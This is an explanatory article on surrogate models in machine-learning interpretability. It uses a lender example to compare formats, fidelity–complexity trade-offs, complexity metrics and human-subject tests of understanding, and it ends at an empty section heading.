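# Measuring how well people understand a model, and how rules, trees and other formats change the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability

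## What is a surrogate model, and why does making it readable cost fidelity?

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complicated one. The complicated model might be a neural network or a random forest, which pools the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Such models often predict well, but nobody can follow their workings from start to finish. That is a problem when someone is entitled to an explanation. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) opens with the common example of a lender that turns down an application and may have to explain the decision to a customer, an auditor or a supervisor in terms they can follow.

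The idea is about thirty years old. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) described TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. They reported that their trees closely matched the networks' predictions, were accurate and were comprehensible. A model can have any one of these properties without the others, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from trying to achieve all three together.

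### Fitting a surrogate and checking it

Researchers call the model they want to explain the black box. The name means that whoever builds the surrogate works only from the black box's inputs and outputs, and makes no use of what happens in between. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set out a recipe that many methods share. With a final check added, it runs as follows:

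1. Collect or generate a set of inputs. The black box's own training data will do, but other inputs will do as well.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output.
3. Train a simple model on these pairs, with the black box's outputs in the place where the true answers would normally go.
4. Take fresh inputs, run both models on them and measure how well they agree.

Step 3 is ordinary model fitting, except that the black box's outputs replace the true labels. Existing solvers for optimal trees and rule lists can therefore produce surrogates too, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes.

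Step 4 measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. For numerical predictions, researchers usually report the typical size of the difference between the two models' outputs.

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the truth. If a lender's black box rejects someone who would have repaid, a faithful surrogate rejects that person too, which raises its fidelity but lowers its accuracy. Two models that are each right about 90% of applicants may agree with each other on every applicant, or on as few as 80%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Because the two measures give different results in experiments, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) scored them separately in *Interpreting Random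 Forests*, which compares 12 ways of simplifying a forest.

A surrogate can also match the black box's outputs for different reasons. Suppose income and postcode are so closely linked in a lender's data that either predicts the other. A surrogate could then use postcode where the black box uses income, and fidelity would hardly change, but a rejected applicant would get the wrong explanation. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which concerns predictions, from internal fidelity, which concerns the process behind them. From here on, "fidelity" means external fidelity.

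The choice of inputs in step 1 also determines coverage, the share of the input space for which the surrogate is meant to hold. A global surrogate has to imitate the black box everywhere, while a local surrogate only has to imitate it for one case and others like it, such as a rejected applicant and people with similar finances.

### One set of decisions in several formats

A lender's black box might approve an application if income is high and debt is low, or if the applicant has a guarantor and savings. It rejects everyone else. In practice nobody would know this logic beforehand, but even if a surrogate recovered it exactly, someone would still have to choose among many formats for writing it down.

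A rule set is a collection of if-then rules that a reader can take one at a time, in any order. The lender's logic needs two rules, with four conditions between them:

- If income is high and debt is low, approve.
- If there is a guarantor and there are savings, approve.

Anyone who satisfies neither rule gets a default answer, which here is rejection. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) also includes a tie-breaker in its definition, for people who satisfy more than one rule. The lender doesn't need one because both rules lead to approval.

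A rule list looks almost the same, but the reader must start at the top and stop at the first rule that applies. Each later rule therefore has an unwritten condition that none of the earlier ones applied. In a medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the third rule appears to predict diabetes for anyone above a certain age and body mass index, but it covers only patients who match neither of the two rules above it, for lung cancer and depression. For the lender, putting "else" in front of the second rule changes nothing, again because both rules lead to approval.

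A decision tree starts from one test and branches on the result, and keeps branching until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. Each path from the top to a leaf amounts to one rule, with the tests along the way as its conditions. As a tree, the lender's logic takes six tests and has seven leaves:

```
Income high?
├─ yes: Debt low?
│       ├─ yes: APPROVE
│       └─ no:  Guarantor?
│               ├─ yes: Savings?
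│               │       ├─ yes: APPROVE
│               │       └─ no:  REJECT
│               └─ no:  REJECT
└─ no:  Guarantor?
        ├─ yes: Savings?
        │       ├─ yes: APPROVE
        │       └─ no:  REJECT
        └─ no:  REJECT
```

A surrogate tree can match the black box well in one branch and poorly in another, so it is also useful to measure fidelity for each leaf rather than only for the whole tree. *ReasonX* (2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as the leaf for inputs that reach that leaf.

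A decision table puts the conditions in its upper rows and the decision at the bottom, so that each column is one rule. A dash marks a condition that makes no difference in that column.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income high? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Debt low? | yes | no | no | no | – | – | – |
| Guarantor? | – | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
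| Savings? | – | yes | no | – | yes | no | – |
| Decision | approve | approve | reject | reject | approve | reject | reject |

In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) used tables like this to display rules they had extracted from neural networks for credit scoring. They required that no applicant could fit more than one column, so it is quite easy for an expert to check the table for gaps and contradictions.

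A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A weight's sign gives the direction of the feature's effect, and its size gives the strength.

A scorecard is a version of this for use by hand that gives a small whole number of points for each simple condition. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) attributes the popularity of such scores to how quickly people can work them out without a calculator. In an example from Lumadjeng and colleagues, a credit-card customer gets five points for high use of the credit limit, three for a short time in employment and one for low age, and a customer with six or more points is considered a default risk. They call a scorecard a tally if every condition counts for one point.

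A scorecard can almost reproduce the lender's decisions. It gives one point each for high income and low debt, two each for a guarantor and savings, and approves applicants with at least four points. Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers, and the scorecard matches the black box on 15 of them. The exception is the applicant with high income and low debt but no guarantor or savings, whom the black box approves but the scorecard rejects with only two points.

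No other choice of weights would do better. To match the black box everywhere, the weights for income and low debt would have to add up to at least the threshold, and so would the weights for guarantor and savings. All four weights would then total at least twice the threshold. But the weights for income and guarantor would also have to add up to less than the threshold, as would those for low debt and savings, so the same four weights would have to total less than twice the threshold.

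Whether 15 out of 16 is good enough depends on how many real applicants have the one combination that the scorecard gets wrong. If 30% do, the scorecard's fidelity on real applicants is only 0.70.

### Fidelity against complexity

The scorecard loses fidelity because of its format. Trees, rule sets and rule lists don't have that limit, since all three can express the same decisions, as Lakkaraju and colleagues note. They lose fidelity when someone shortens them. Without its second rule, the lender's rule set agrees with the black box on 13 of the 16 combinations. If it is shortened further to "approve if income is high", it agrees on 11. A surrogate with no conditions, which rejects everybody, still agrees on 9, so a fidelity score above one half can mean very little.

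One can state the choice between these versions as an optimisation problem in two ways. The first sets a limit on complexity, where *g* is a candidate surrogate and *k* is the largest size allowed:

maximise fidelity(*g*) subject to complexity(*g*) ≤ *k*

The second charges a price for complexity instead:

maximise fidelity(*g*) − λ × complexity(*g*)

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe the design goal in this second, penalised form, and suggest basing the penalty on sparsity, tree depth or the number of rules. The number λ sets how much agreement one is willing to give up to remove one condition. With λ at 0.05 per condition, the lender's full rule set scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and beats the single rule, which scores 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.71. With λ at 0.11, the single rule wins by 0.59 to 0.56. When λ is above 0.125, the version that rejects everybody scores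 highest of the four.

Real black boxes are seldom as simple as this lender. The boundary between approval and rejection may curve and double back, whereas each leaf of an ordinary classification tree gives a single answer for a block of inputs. A tree with fewer leaves therefore follows the boundary less closely. Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, using the black box to label a grid of points and then fitting trees of different sizes to the grid. A tree of depth 5 (at most five tests on any path) with 7 leaves agrees with the black box on 92% of the points. Achieving higher fidelity than the best tree of a given size requires a larger tree. The Pareto frontier is the set of best available combinations of fidelity and simplicity, where neither can improve except at the other's expense.

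A surrogate can sometimes have perfect fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be turned into a single tree that behaves identically, and an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. But even that tree may be far too big to read. Páez argues more generally, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, that if all the missing detail were put back into a surrogate, it would become the model it was supposed to explain.

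### Giving up coverage instead

Another way to improve the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability is to have the surrogate cover only part of the input space, since a winding boundary can look nearly straight from close up. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that inside a well-chosen region of their toy problem, a tree with the same depth of 5 and the same 7 leaves could score at least 0.92, or a smaller tree could match that figure.

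Their experiments mostly support this. They trained a neural network on two interlocking half-moons of points, drew circles of different sizes around one point and fitted a weighted model inside each circle. Agreement with the network rose as the circle shrank, then levelled off. When they fitted trees to another black box without limiting the trees' size, the trees became simpler as the region shrank. These are small demonstrations, mostly on artificial two-dimensional data, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real application.

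In the half-moon experiment, the weight on the first feature was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. If that feature were an applicant's age, greater age would count in the applicant's favour in a broad explanation and against them in a narrow one, for the same decision. A surrogate that holds only for a tiny region is also of little use to anyone outside it. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a third objective alongside fidelity and complexity, and prefer the wider surrogate when the other two are equal. They also recommend fitting surrogates over a range of regions instead of just one.

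### What the complexity term stands for

Fidelity and coverage describe the relation between two models, and a computer can estimate both without input from people. Complexity is in practice also something a computer can count, such as leaves, rules or weights, but it serves as a proxy for how well people understand the model. Limiting it assumes that people understand smaller models better.

Mairhöfer and colleagues call their count of components "one surrogate for interpretability" and concede that splits in a tree and coefficients in a linear model are not fully comparable. In the lender example, a limit of five tests or conditions would admit the rule set, which has four, and exclude the tree, which has six, although the two approve exactly the same applicants. That would be arbitrary unless people found the rules easier to use than the tree. Páez found very limited evidence on which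 formats people understand better, and called for experiments that measure how accurately, quickly and confidently people can work with each.

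## What do size and functional complexity measure, and what do they miss?

Testing people takes time and money, so researchers usually use a score that a computer can calculate as the complexity term. Some scores measure size by counting the parts of the written model, such as its leaves or rules. Others measure functional complexity, which depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, not on how it is written. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with metrics for evaluating explanations without human participants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They still call evaluation with people the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone.

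### Counting the parts of a written model

Researchers measure size differently for each format. For a tree, they use the number of leaves, the total number of nodes (tests and leaves) or the depth. For rules, they count the rules or their conditions, and for a linear model, they count the nonzero weights.

Even within one format, different counts suit different readers. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) separates local complexity, the number of conditions in the one rule or path that applies to a case, from global complexity, which grows with the number and length of the rules and the amount of branching. The lender's tree has seven leaves, but an applicant with high income and low debt gets a decision after two tests and only needs to follow those. An auditor checking the whole policy has to read every leaf.

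Comparing sizes across formats is harder, because it isn't clear whether one leaf should count the same as one rule. The lender's tree has seven leaves and its rule set has only two rules, but four of the leaves are rejections, which the rule set covers with a single default.

The contents of a unit can vary too. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) introduces a model that averages 120 components, and compares it with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees and has 1,708 leaves, and RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms and has 131 terms. The gap between 120 and 1,708 is probably large enough to be meaningful despite the different units. But the gap between 120 and 131 is a poor guide to the models' relative complexity, because RuleFit's rules typically have three or four conditions each. The paper acknowledges that its component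 count understates the difference between these two models.

Leaves vary even more. Mairhöfer and colleagues included SLIM, a method that puts a whole linear model in each leaf instead of a single answer, and so may need fewer splits than an ordinary tree. Counting only leaves would then make the surrogate seem simpler, when its complexity had moved into the leaves. Counting the coefficients as well avoids this, but brings back the problem of comparing them with splits.

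*Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) raises the same objection to comparing coefficients with nodes, and instead uses Jo and colleagues' "decision complexity", the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. This puts every format on the same scale. However, it still counts a threshold in a tree and a weight in a sum as equal work for the reader, and whether they are equal depends on how people read them.

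### Scoring the function instead

One way to avoid choosing a unit is to ignore the written model altogether. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three measures that work for any model, including one that nobody can open. They start by splitting the model's prediction into parts:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + IA(x)

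Here f₀ is the average prediction. Each fⱼ is a main effect, the part of the prediction that depends on feature *j* alone. IA(x) is the remainder, which comes from interactions between features. A main effect is estimated by moving the feature in small steps, averaging the resulting changes in the prediction over cases with similar values of that feature, and adding up these averages.

To estimate the **number of features** a model uses, the algorithm takes a sample of cases, replaces one feature's value in each with a value from another case, and checks whether any prediction changes. If one does, the model uses that feature. In a test with decision trees on housing data, this estimate differed from the true count by 0.28 features on average with 10 sampled cases, and by 0.02 with 50.

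**Interaction strength.** This is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects fail to explain:

IAS = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f_main(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f₀)²

The sums run over the cases in the data, and f_main is f₀ plus all the main effects. The score is zero if the effects of the features are additive.

To compute **main effect complexity**, the algorithm approximates each main effect with straight segments, adding segments until they explain at least 95% of its variance or their number reaches a set maximum. An effect that needs *K* segments, of which *s* have a slope, scores *K* + *s* − 1. A straight line and a single step between two flat segments therefore both score 1. The model's score is the average over its features, with more weight on features whose effects vary more.

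The lender's black box is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the four features are independent, each is equally likely to be yes or no, and approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0.

1. The black box approves 7 of the 16 combinations, so the average is 7/16 and the variance is 7/16 × 9/16 = 63/256.
2. An applicant with high income has a 5/8 chance of approval, and one without it has a 1/4 chance. These are 3/16 above and 3/16 below the average, so income's main effect has a variance of (3/16)² = 9/256.
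3. The other three features have main effects of the same size. Together the four explain 36/256.
4. The remaining 27/256 comes from interactions, so the interaction strength is 27/63, or about 0.43.

Most of the unexplained part comes from applicants with exactly two yeses. The main effects add up to the same prediction, 7/16, for all six possible pairs of yeses. But the black box approves two of the pairs and rejects the other four, because its decision depends on which two answers are yes.

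The rule set, the tree and the decision table all have an interaction strength of 0.43, because they make the same decisions and the calculation does not depend on rules or branches. Any score that depends only on the function will be equal for all three, even if people find one of them much easier to use.

| | Rule set | Tree | Decision table | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 rules | 7 leaves | 7 columns | 4 weights |
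| Number of features | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction strength | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scorecard differs only because it gets one combination wrong and so computes a slightly different function. Its interaction strength also depends on which output is measured. It is 0 for the total score, because the points are added together, and becomes 0.33 only after the threshold turns the total into a yes or no.

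Interaction strength also depends on the mix of applicants. With the same lender's rules, it falls from 0.43 to about 0.35 if only one applicant in ten has a guarantor and one in ten has savings, with the two still independent.

Interaction strength is useful to know because, when interactions are strong, an average effect can be a poor guide to any individual case. On average, high income raises the chance of approval from 1/4 to 5/8, but it makes no difference to someone with a guarantor and savings, and it decides the outcome for someone with low debt and neither of those. Molnar and colleagues use a simulation to show the same problem in plots of feature effects.

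Interaction strength is also linked to fidelity, because it is the share of variation missed by a surrogate that sums the main effects. A high value therefore suggests that an additive format may not be faithful. For yes-or-no decisions, though, it can overstate the problem. The lender's interaction strength is 0.43, but the scorecard agrees with the black box on 15 of the 16 combinations.

Results on real data show that these scores can be a poor guide to readability. Molnar and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to four datasets, including trees with a depth of at most 2, and so at most four leaves. On a superconductor dataset, such a tree used three features and had an interaction strength of 0.22. A random forest that used all 81 features had an only slightly higher interaction strength of 0.25.

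On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, the small tree had a main effect complexity of 3.0, against 1.7 for the random forest. The tree used a single feature, so its four leaves form a staircase with three steps, which takes three parameters to describe. (Its measured interaction strength of 0.02 is estimation error, because a model with one feature cannot have interactions.) Most people would surely rather read four leaves than a forest. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore the model's structure and can be large for short trees.

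### The length of the shortest program

Each of Molnar's measures describes one trait of a function, while Kolmogorov complexity is meant to capture all of a function's complexity in one number. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *g*, written *K*(*g*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g* on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this to describe the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity without mentioning any format. The central definition is an error function for a black box *f*:

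ε_f(*k*) = inf { error(*f*, *g*) : *K*(*g*) ≤ *k* }

This is the lowest error any surrogate can achieve with a program of at most *k* bits. (The "inf" covers cases where surrogates approach this error without reaching it.) It is the first optimisation problem from the previous section, with program length in place of leaves or rules. As *k* grows, the error can only fall or stay the same, and it reaches zero by the time *k* equals *K*(*f*).

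Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*) − *c*, where the constant *c* depends only on the machine, then *f* and *g* disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shorter program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*).

I think this limit on surrogates is weaker in practice than it sounds, in two ways.

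It concerns the complexity of the black box's function, and even a very large black box can compute a simple function. The lender's black box could be a neural network with a million weights, and two rules would still reproduce its outputs exactly.

The theorem also guarantees only that the models disagree on at least one input. Rao derives a lower bound on the error, but the proof covers only worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any single input. For yes-or-no decisions, the worst-case error is 1 if two models disagree on any input. The lender's scorecard has an average error of 1/16, but its worst-case error is 1, the same as that of a surrogate that got every applicant wrong.

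Rao gives an upper bound on the program length needed to approximate a smooth function. Suppose a black box has *d* features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Then a surrogate with error at most δ can be written as a program of length at most on the order of (*L*/δ)^*d* × log(*L*/δ). The proof cuts the input space into a grid of boxes and gives each box one value. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 boxes and ten features make ten billion. A program of the bound's length is always enough, but a particular black box may need a much shorter one.

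Kolmogorov complexity has the same limitation as interaction strength when it comes to format. The lender's tree and rule set compute one function, so they have one Kolmogorov complexity between them. The choice of machine does affect the number, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant *c* such that, for every function *g*,

|K_U₁(*g*) − K_U₂(*g*)| ≤ *c*

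This is because either machine can run the other's programs through a translator whose length does not depend on *g*. Rao notes that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but surrogates that people can read are small. A plain list of the lender's 16 decisions takes 16 bits, and a translator could easily be longer. For models this small, the choice of machine could determine which of two surrogates counts as simpler.

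No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so Rao replaces it with estimates for each format. The estimate grows like |*T*| log |*T*| for a tree with |*T*| nodes, and like *rl* log(*rl*) for a list of *r* rules with an average of *l* conditions, so both are again measures of size. The lender's tree has 13 nodes and its two rules have two conditions each, so |*T*| is 13 and *rl* is 4, although the tree and the rules express the same function. The estimates are best read as upper limits on that function's Kolmogorov complexity, because any way of writing a function down gives a program for it, but not necessarily the shortest one.

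Rao also equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but offers no experiments to support this. One reason to doubt it is that a compressed file is shorter than the original text but much harder to read. The paper argues that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. That argument relies on a threshold for human understanding, in bits, that nobody has measured. Rao lists complexity measures closer to human cognition among the open questions.

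Interpretability can also be scored without human participants, based on the kind of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) rates a class of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them, such as what change to an input would change the decision. Under standard assumptions, these questions are easier to answer for a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees than for neural networks. But the rating applies to the whole class, so a tree with seven leaves gets the same rating as one with seven thousand. The paper does not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

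### Freitas's case against size alone

In *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), Freitas argued that size should not be the only criterion for judging how comprehensible a model is. One objection is that size is syntactic and does not reflect what the conditions mean to the reader. If the lender's first rule were "if income is high and debt is high, approve", the rule set would be just as long, but a loan officer would probably find it baffling. Functional complexity would also stay the same, because reversing the debt condition does not change the number of features, the interaction strength or the main effect complexity when the features are independent and equally likely.

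Freitas also pointed out that users sometimes prefer larger models. A doctor may reject a diagnosis based on one or two tests because it leaves out factors the doctor considers relevant, so a short model can be easy to follow and still fail to convince its users. Freitas discussed monotonicity constraints as another way to make models more comprehensible and acceptable. For the lender, such a constraint could require that a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. Counting a model's rules doesn't show whether the model satisfies this constraint.

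The objection is to judging a model more comprehensible only because it is shorter. Size may still matter, and experiments have since tested which aspects of it affect people.

Combining the two kinds of score doesn't solve the problem either. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, proposed the formula

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

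where Nᵢ is the number of pieces of information that go into the model, Nₒ is the number in the explanation, I is the strength of interaction, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, and with conditions or tests as the pieces, the lender's rule set scores 0.36 and its tree 0.33. With rules and leaves as the pieces, the scores are 0.44 and 0.32. The gap is about four times as large, purely because of the choice of unit. Islam and colleagues also describe interaction as correlation among features, but these are different things: the lender's four features are independent and still interact.

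### Why researchers use these scores anyway

Computed scores have advantages over people's ratings. Two teams that count the nodes of the same tree will get the same answer, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and their cultural background. They also warn of confirmation bias when developers evaluate their own systems. Even the more elaborate scores are easy to obtain, as scikit-explain's documentation page *Feature Interactions* shows ready-made functions for interaction strength and main effect complexity.

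A computer can also use such a score while searching for a model. As Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) describe in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, many learning algorithms minimise the training error plus a weighted penalty for complexity, much as in the penalised problem in the previous section. The algorithm may have to evaluate the penalty for a huge number of candidates, too many to ask people about each one. Karl and colleagues argue that it is often unclear how to set the trade-off in advance, and prefer to keep the objectives separate and let an expert choose from the best combinations afterwards.

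Molnar and colleagues did this for models that predict white wine quality on a scale from 0 to 10. Their search ran for 500 iterations and produced 27 models with different trade-offs between error and the three complexity measures. The most accurate had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64. Among the models whose main effects were all straight lines, the most accurate had an average error of 0.58 and no interactions. Someone choosing between these two models can see how much accuracy they would lose by taking the one with simpler behaviour. That would be hard to learn from a count of parts, because the two models have quite different structures.

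Size measures are most informative for comparing models of the same format. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but compared size only within model families, because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across families. They counted non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees.

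Among decision trees, they found that an algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees produced clearly smaller trees than the standard method. Its predictions were only slightly worse, but training took about a hundred times as long. Both methods produce ordinary decision trees, so their node counts can be compared directly. Billa and colleagues describe such counts as bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model, but they did not measure anyone's effort.

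## How can a person's understanding of a model be measured?

Researchers measure understanding itself by giving people a model or an explanation and testing what they can do with it. A common starting point is simulatability, a term Lipton (2016) used in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton's more practical version requires that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time.

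By that standard, no format is interpretable in itself, since a very long rule list or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also suggested there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction, much like the global and local complexity described earlier. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective. Lipton thought the limits of human cognition might narrow the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, but that is still roughly the difference between a few seconds and a few hours, so the definition isn't much use without experiments.

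Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation:

- In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. Loan officers might use a surrogate to look for applicants whom the black box wrongly rejected.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the lender's decision about an invented applicant. They don't need to be experts, so it is cheaper and easier to find enough of them.
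- In functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody takes part, and researchers use computed scores like those in the previous section.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. For example, counting a decision tree's leaves is reasonable if someone has already shown that people understand trees better when they have fewer leaves.

Most of the experiments below are human-grounded. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concede in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that success on such tasks doesn't always carry over to real decisions made with an AI. They regard this success as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict a model in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them in practice.

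### Five ways to test someone

Suppose a participant has the lender's two rules and reads about an applicant with high income, high debt, a guarantor and no savings.

In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output, such as whether the lender approves this applicant. The correct prediction here is no, because the applicant has too much debt to meet the first rule and too little savings to meet the second. Doshi-Velez and Kim count a prediction as correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong about the applicant. Participants only have to read the rules if they stay on the screen, but otherwise they must have learned them.

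In counterfactual simulation, the participant identifies what would change the model's output. If a lender has rejected an applicant, for example, the participant names a single change that would lead to approval, such as lower debt or having savings. Rejected applicants often want to know this. Answering takes more than following one path through the model, because the participant has to search through the possible changes.

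Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a variant that is easier to run on a large scale. They changed the input themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, as in "the applicant pays off the debt; what does the lender decide now?" *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same variant to evaluate language models' explanations. If participants can see the whole rule set, the task is forward simulation with a second applicant. The test differs when the explanation covers only the original case, because participants then have to judge whether it still holds after the change.

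Participants can also judge whether a statement about the model is true, and one statement may cover many inputs. For example, the statement "the lender never approves anyone with high debt" is false, because the lender approves applicants with high debt if they have a guarantor and savings. The lender approves only two of the eight combinations with high debt, so someone who tried a few applicants could easily miss the exceptions. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked questions of this kind about mathematical formulas, such as whether the result could become negative as one variable moved through an interval and the others stayed fixed.

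A harder test is deciding whether two models are equivalent. A participant might see the lender's rule set next to its tree or scorecard and be asked whether the two always give the same decision. The tree matches the rule set, but the scorecard gets one combination wrong. A single mismatch proves that two models differ, whereas proving equivalence requires checking all 16 combinations or reasoning about the logic. An auditor faces this problem when a lender rewrites its policy and says that its decisions haven't changed.

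Finally, participants can describe the rule in words. A complete answer would be "It approves people with high income and low debt, and people with a guarantor and savings." Someone who answers "It likes people who are good with money" has given an incomplete description, but might still predict many decisions correctly. Open answers are hard to get right by guessing, but someone has to mark them. Baer and colleagues had two coders independently sort 200 such answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern found, and the coders agreed on 173.

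These tests can give different results for the same person. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, describe a framework by Speith that splits understanding into six abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Forward simulation measures predicting, while putting the rule into words is closer to explaining.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

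A participant can do well on a simulation test without understanding the model. The lender rejects 9 of the 16 combinations, so someone who always answers "reject" scores 56% if each combination comes up once. Using equal numbers of approvals and rejections lowers that score to 50%.

Knowledge of the subject is a bigger problem, because people can use it to predict a model's decisions without understanding the model. If a black box is correct for 90% of loan applicants, a loan officer who always knows who will repay would predict 90% of its decisions. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test cases so that, for each possible output, the model was right half the time. Someone who always predicts the correct answer then scores only 50%.

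They took three further precautions. Participants predicted the outputs before and after seeing the explanations, so each person's first score served as a baseline. In the forward test, the test cases were different from the explained cases, because an explanation can give away the output of the case it explains. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that applied to very few cases could look better than it was.

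With these controls, most explanations made little measurable difference. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on five kinds of explanation and collected more than 2,100 answers. The black boxes were two neural networks. One classified film reviews, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Two of the explanation methods, LIME and Anchor, produce local surrogates. LIME fits a small weighted model around one case, and Anchor finds rules that hold near that case.

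On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points from an average baseline of 71%. Anchor raised it by 5 points, which was too little to rule out chance. Neither method clearly helped with the film reviews. The margins of error were around 9 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Correct answers, time, confidence and ratings

The share of correct answers is the most direct score, but it stops being useful when almost everyone gets almost everything right. Response time can still distinguish two models in that case, but it is hard to interpret without accuracy because people can answer faster by being less careful.

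Researchers can also ask participants how sure they are of each answer. This matters because a loan officer who is wrong but confident probably won't ask a colleague for help. Labarta and colleagues tested 455 people on heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. Average accuracy was 51.4%, but average confidence was 73%.

Virgolin and colleagues combined correctness and confidence in one score. Their 334 respondents each answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One question gave the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and asked which of four numbers was closest to the output, which is −41. For each group of similar formulas, the score was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

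This score can be higher for a formula that misleads people without their noticing, because the average includes their confidence in wrong answers. Suppose half the answers about a formula are correct. If people are fully confident when they are right and not at all confident when they are wrong, the average confidence is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If they are fully confident every time, the score doubles to 0.5. Reporting accuracy and average confidence separately would avoid this problem.

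Researchers can also ask people how easy a model is to understand or how good an explanation is. In one of the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim list, people see two explanations and choose the better one. Ratings are easy to collect, but they can be a poor guide to how well people perform. Hase and Bansal's participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". In the film-review task, these ratings had no clear relation to correct answers. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

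One reason for the gap is that people can't account for mistakes they haven't noticed. Someone who skims the lender's rules and concludes that high income is enough will probably find them very easy. They would be right about 11 of the 16 combinations and, without feedback, would have no reason to think they were wrong about the other five. Ratings may also reflect how detailed or professional an explanation looks, which doesn't necessarily help people predict the model's output.

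This matters most if developers use ratings as a target. Lipton warned that explanations optimised to satisfy people's subjective demands could end up plausible but misleading. It is harder to do well on performance tests with such explanations. Each test question also has a definite answer, so researchers can give the same questions to a computer model of a reader. They can also use the same questions to compare how well people understand tables, trees and rules, which is the subject of *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011).

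### Agreeing with the surrogate or with the black box

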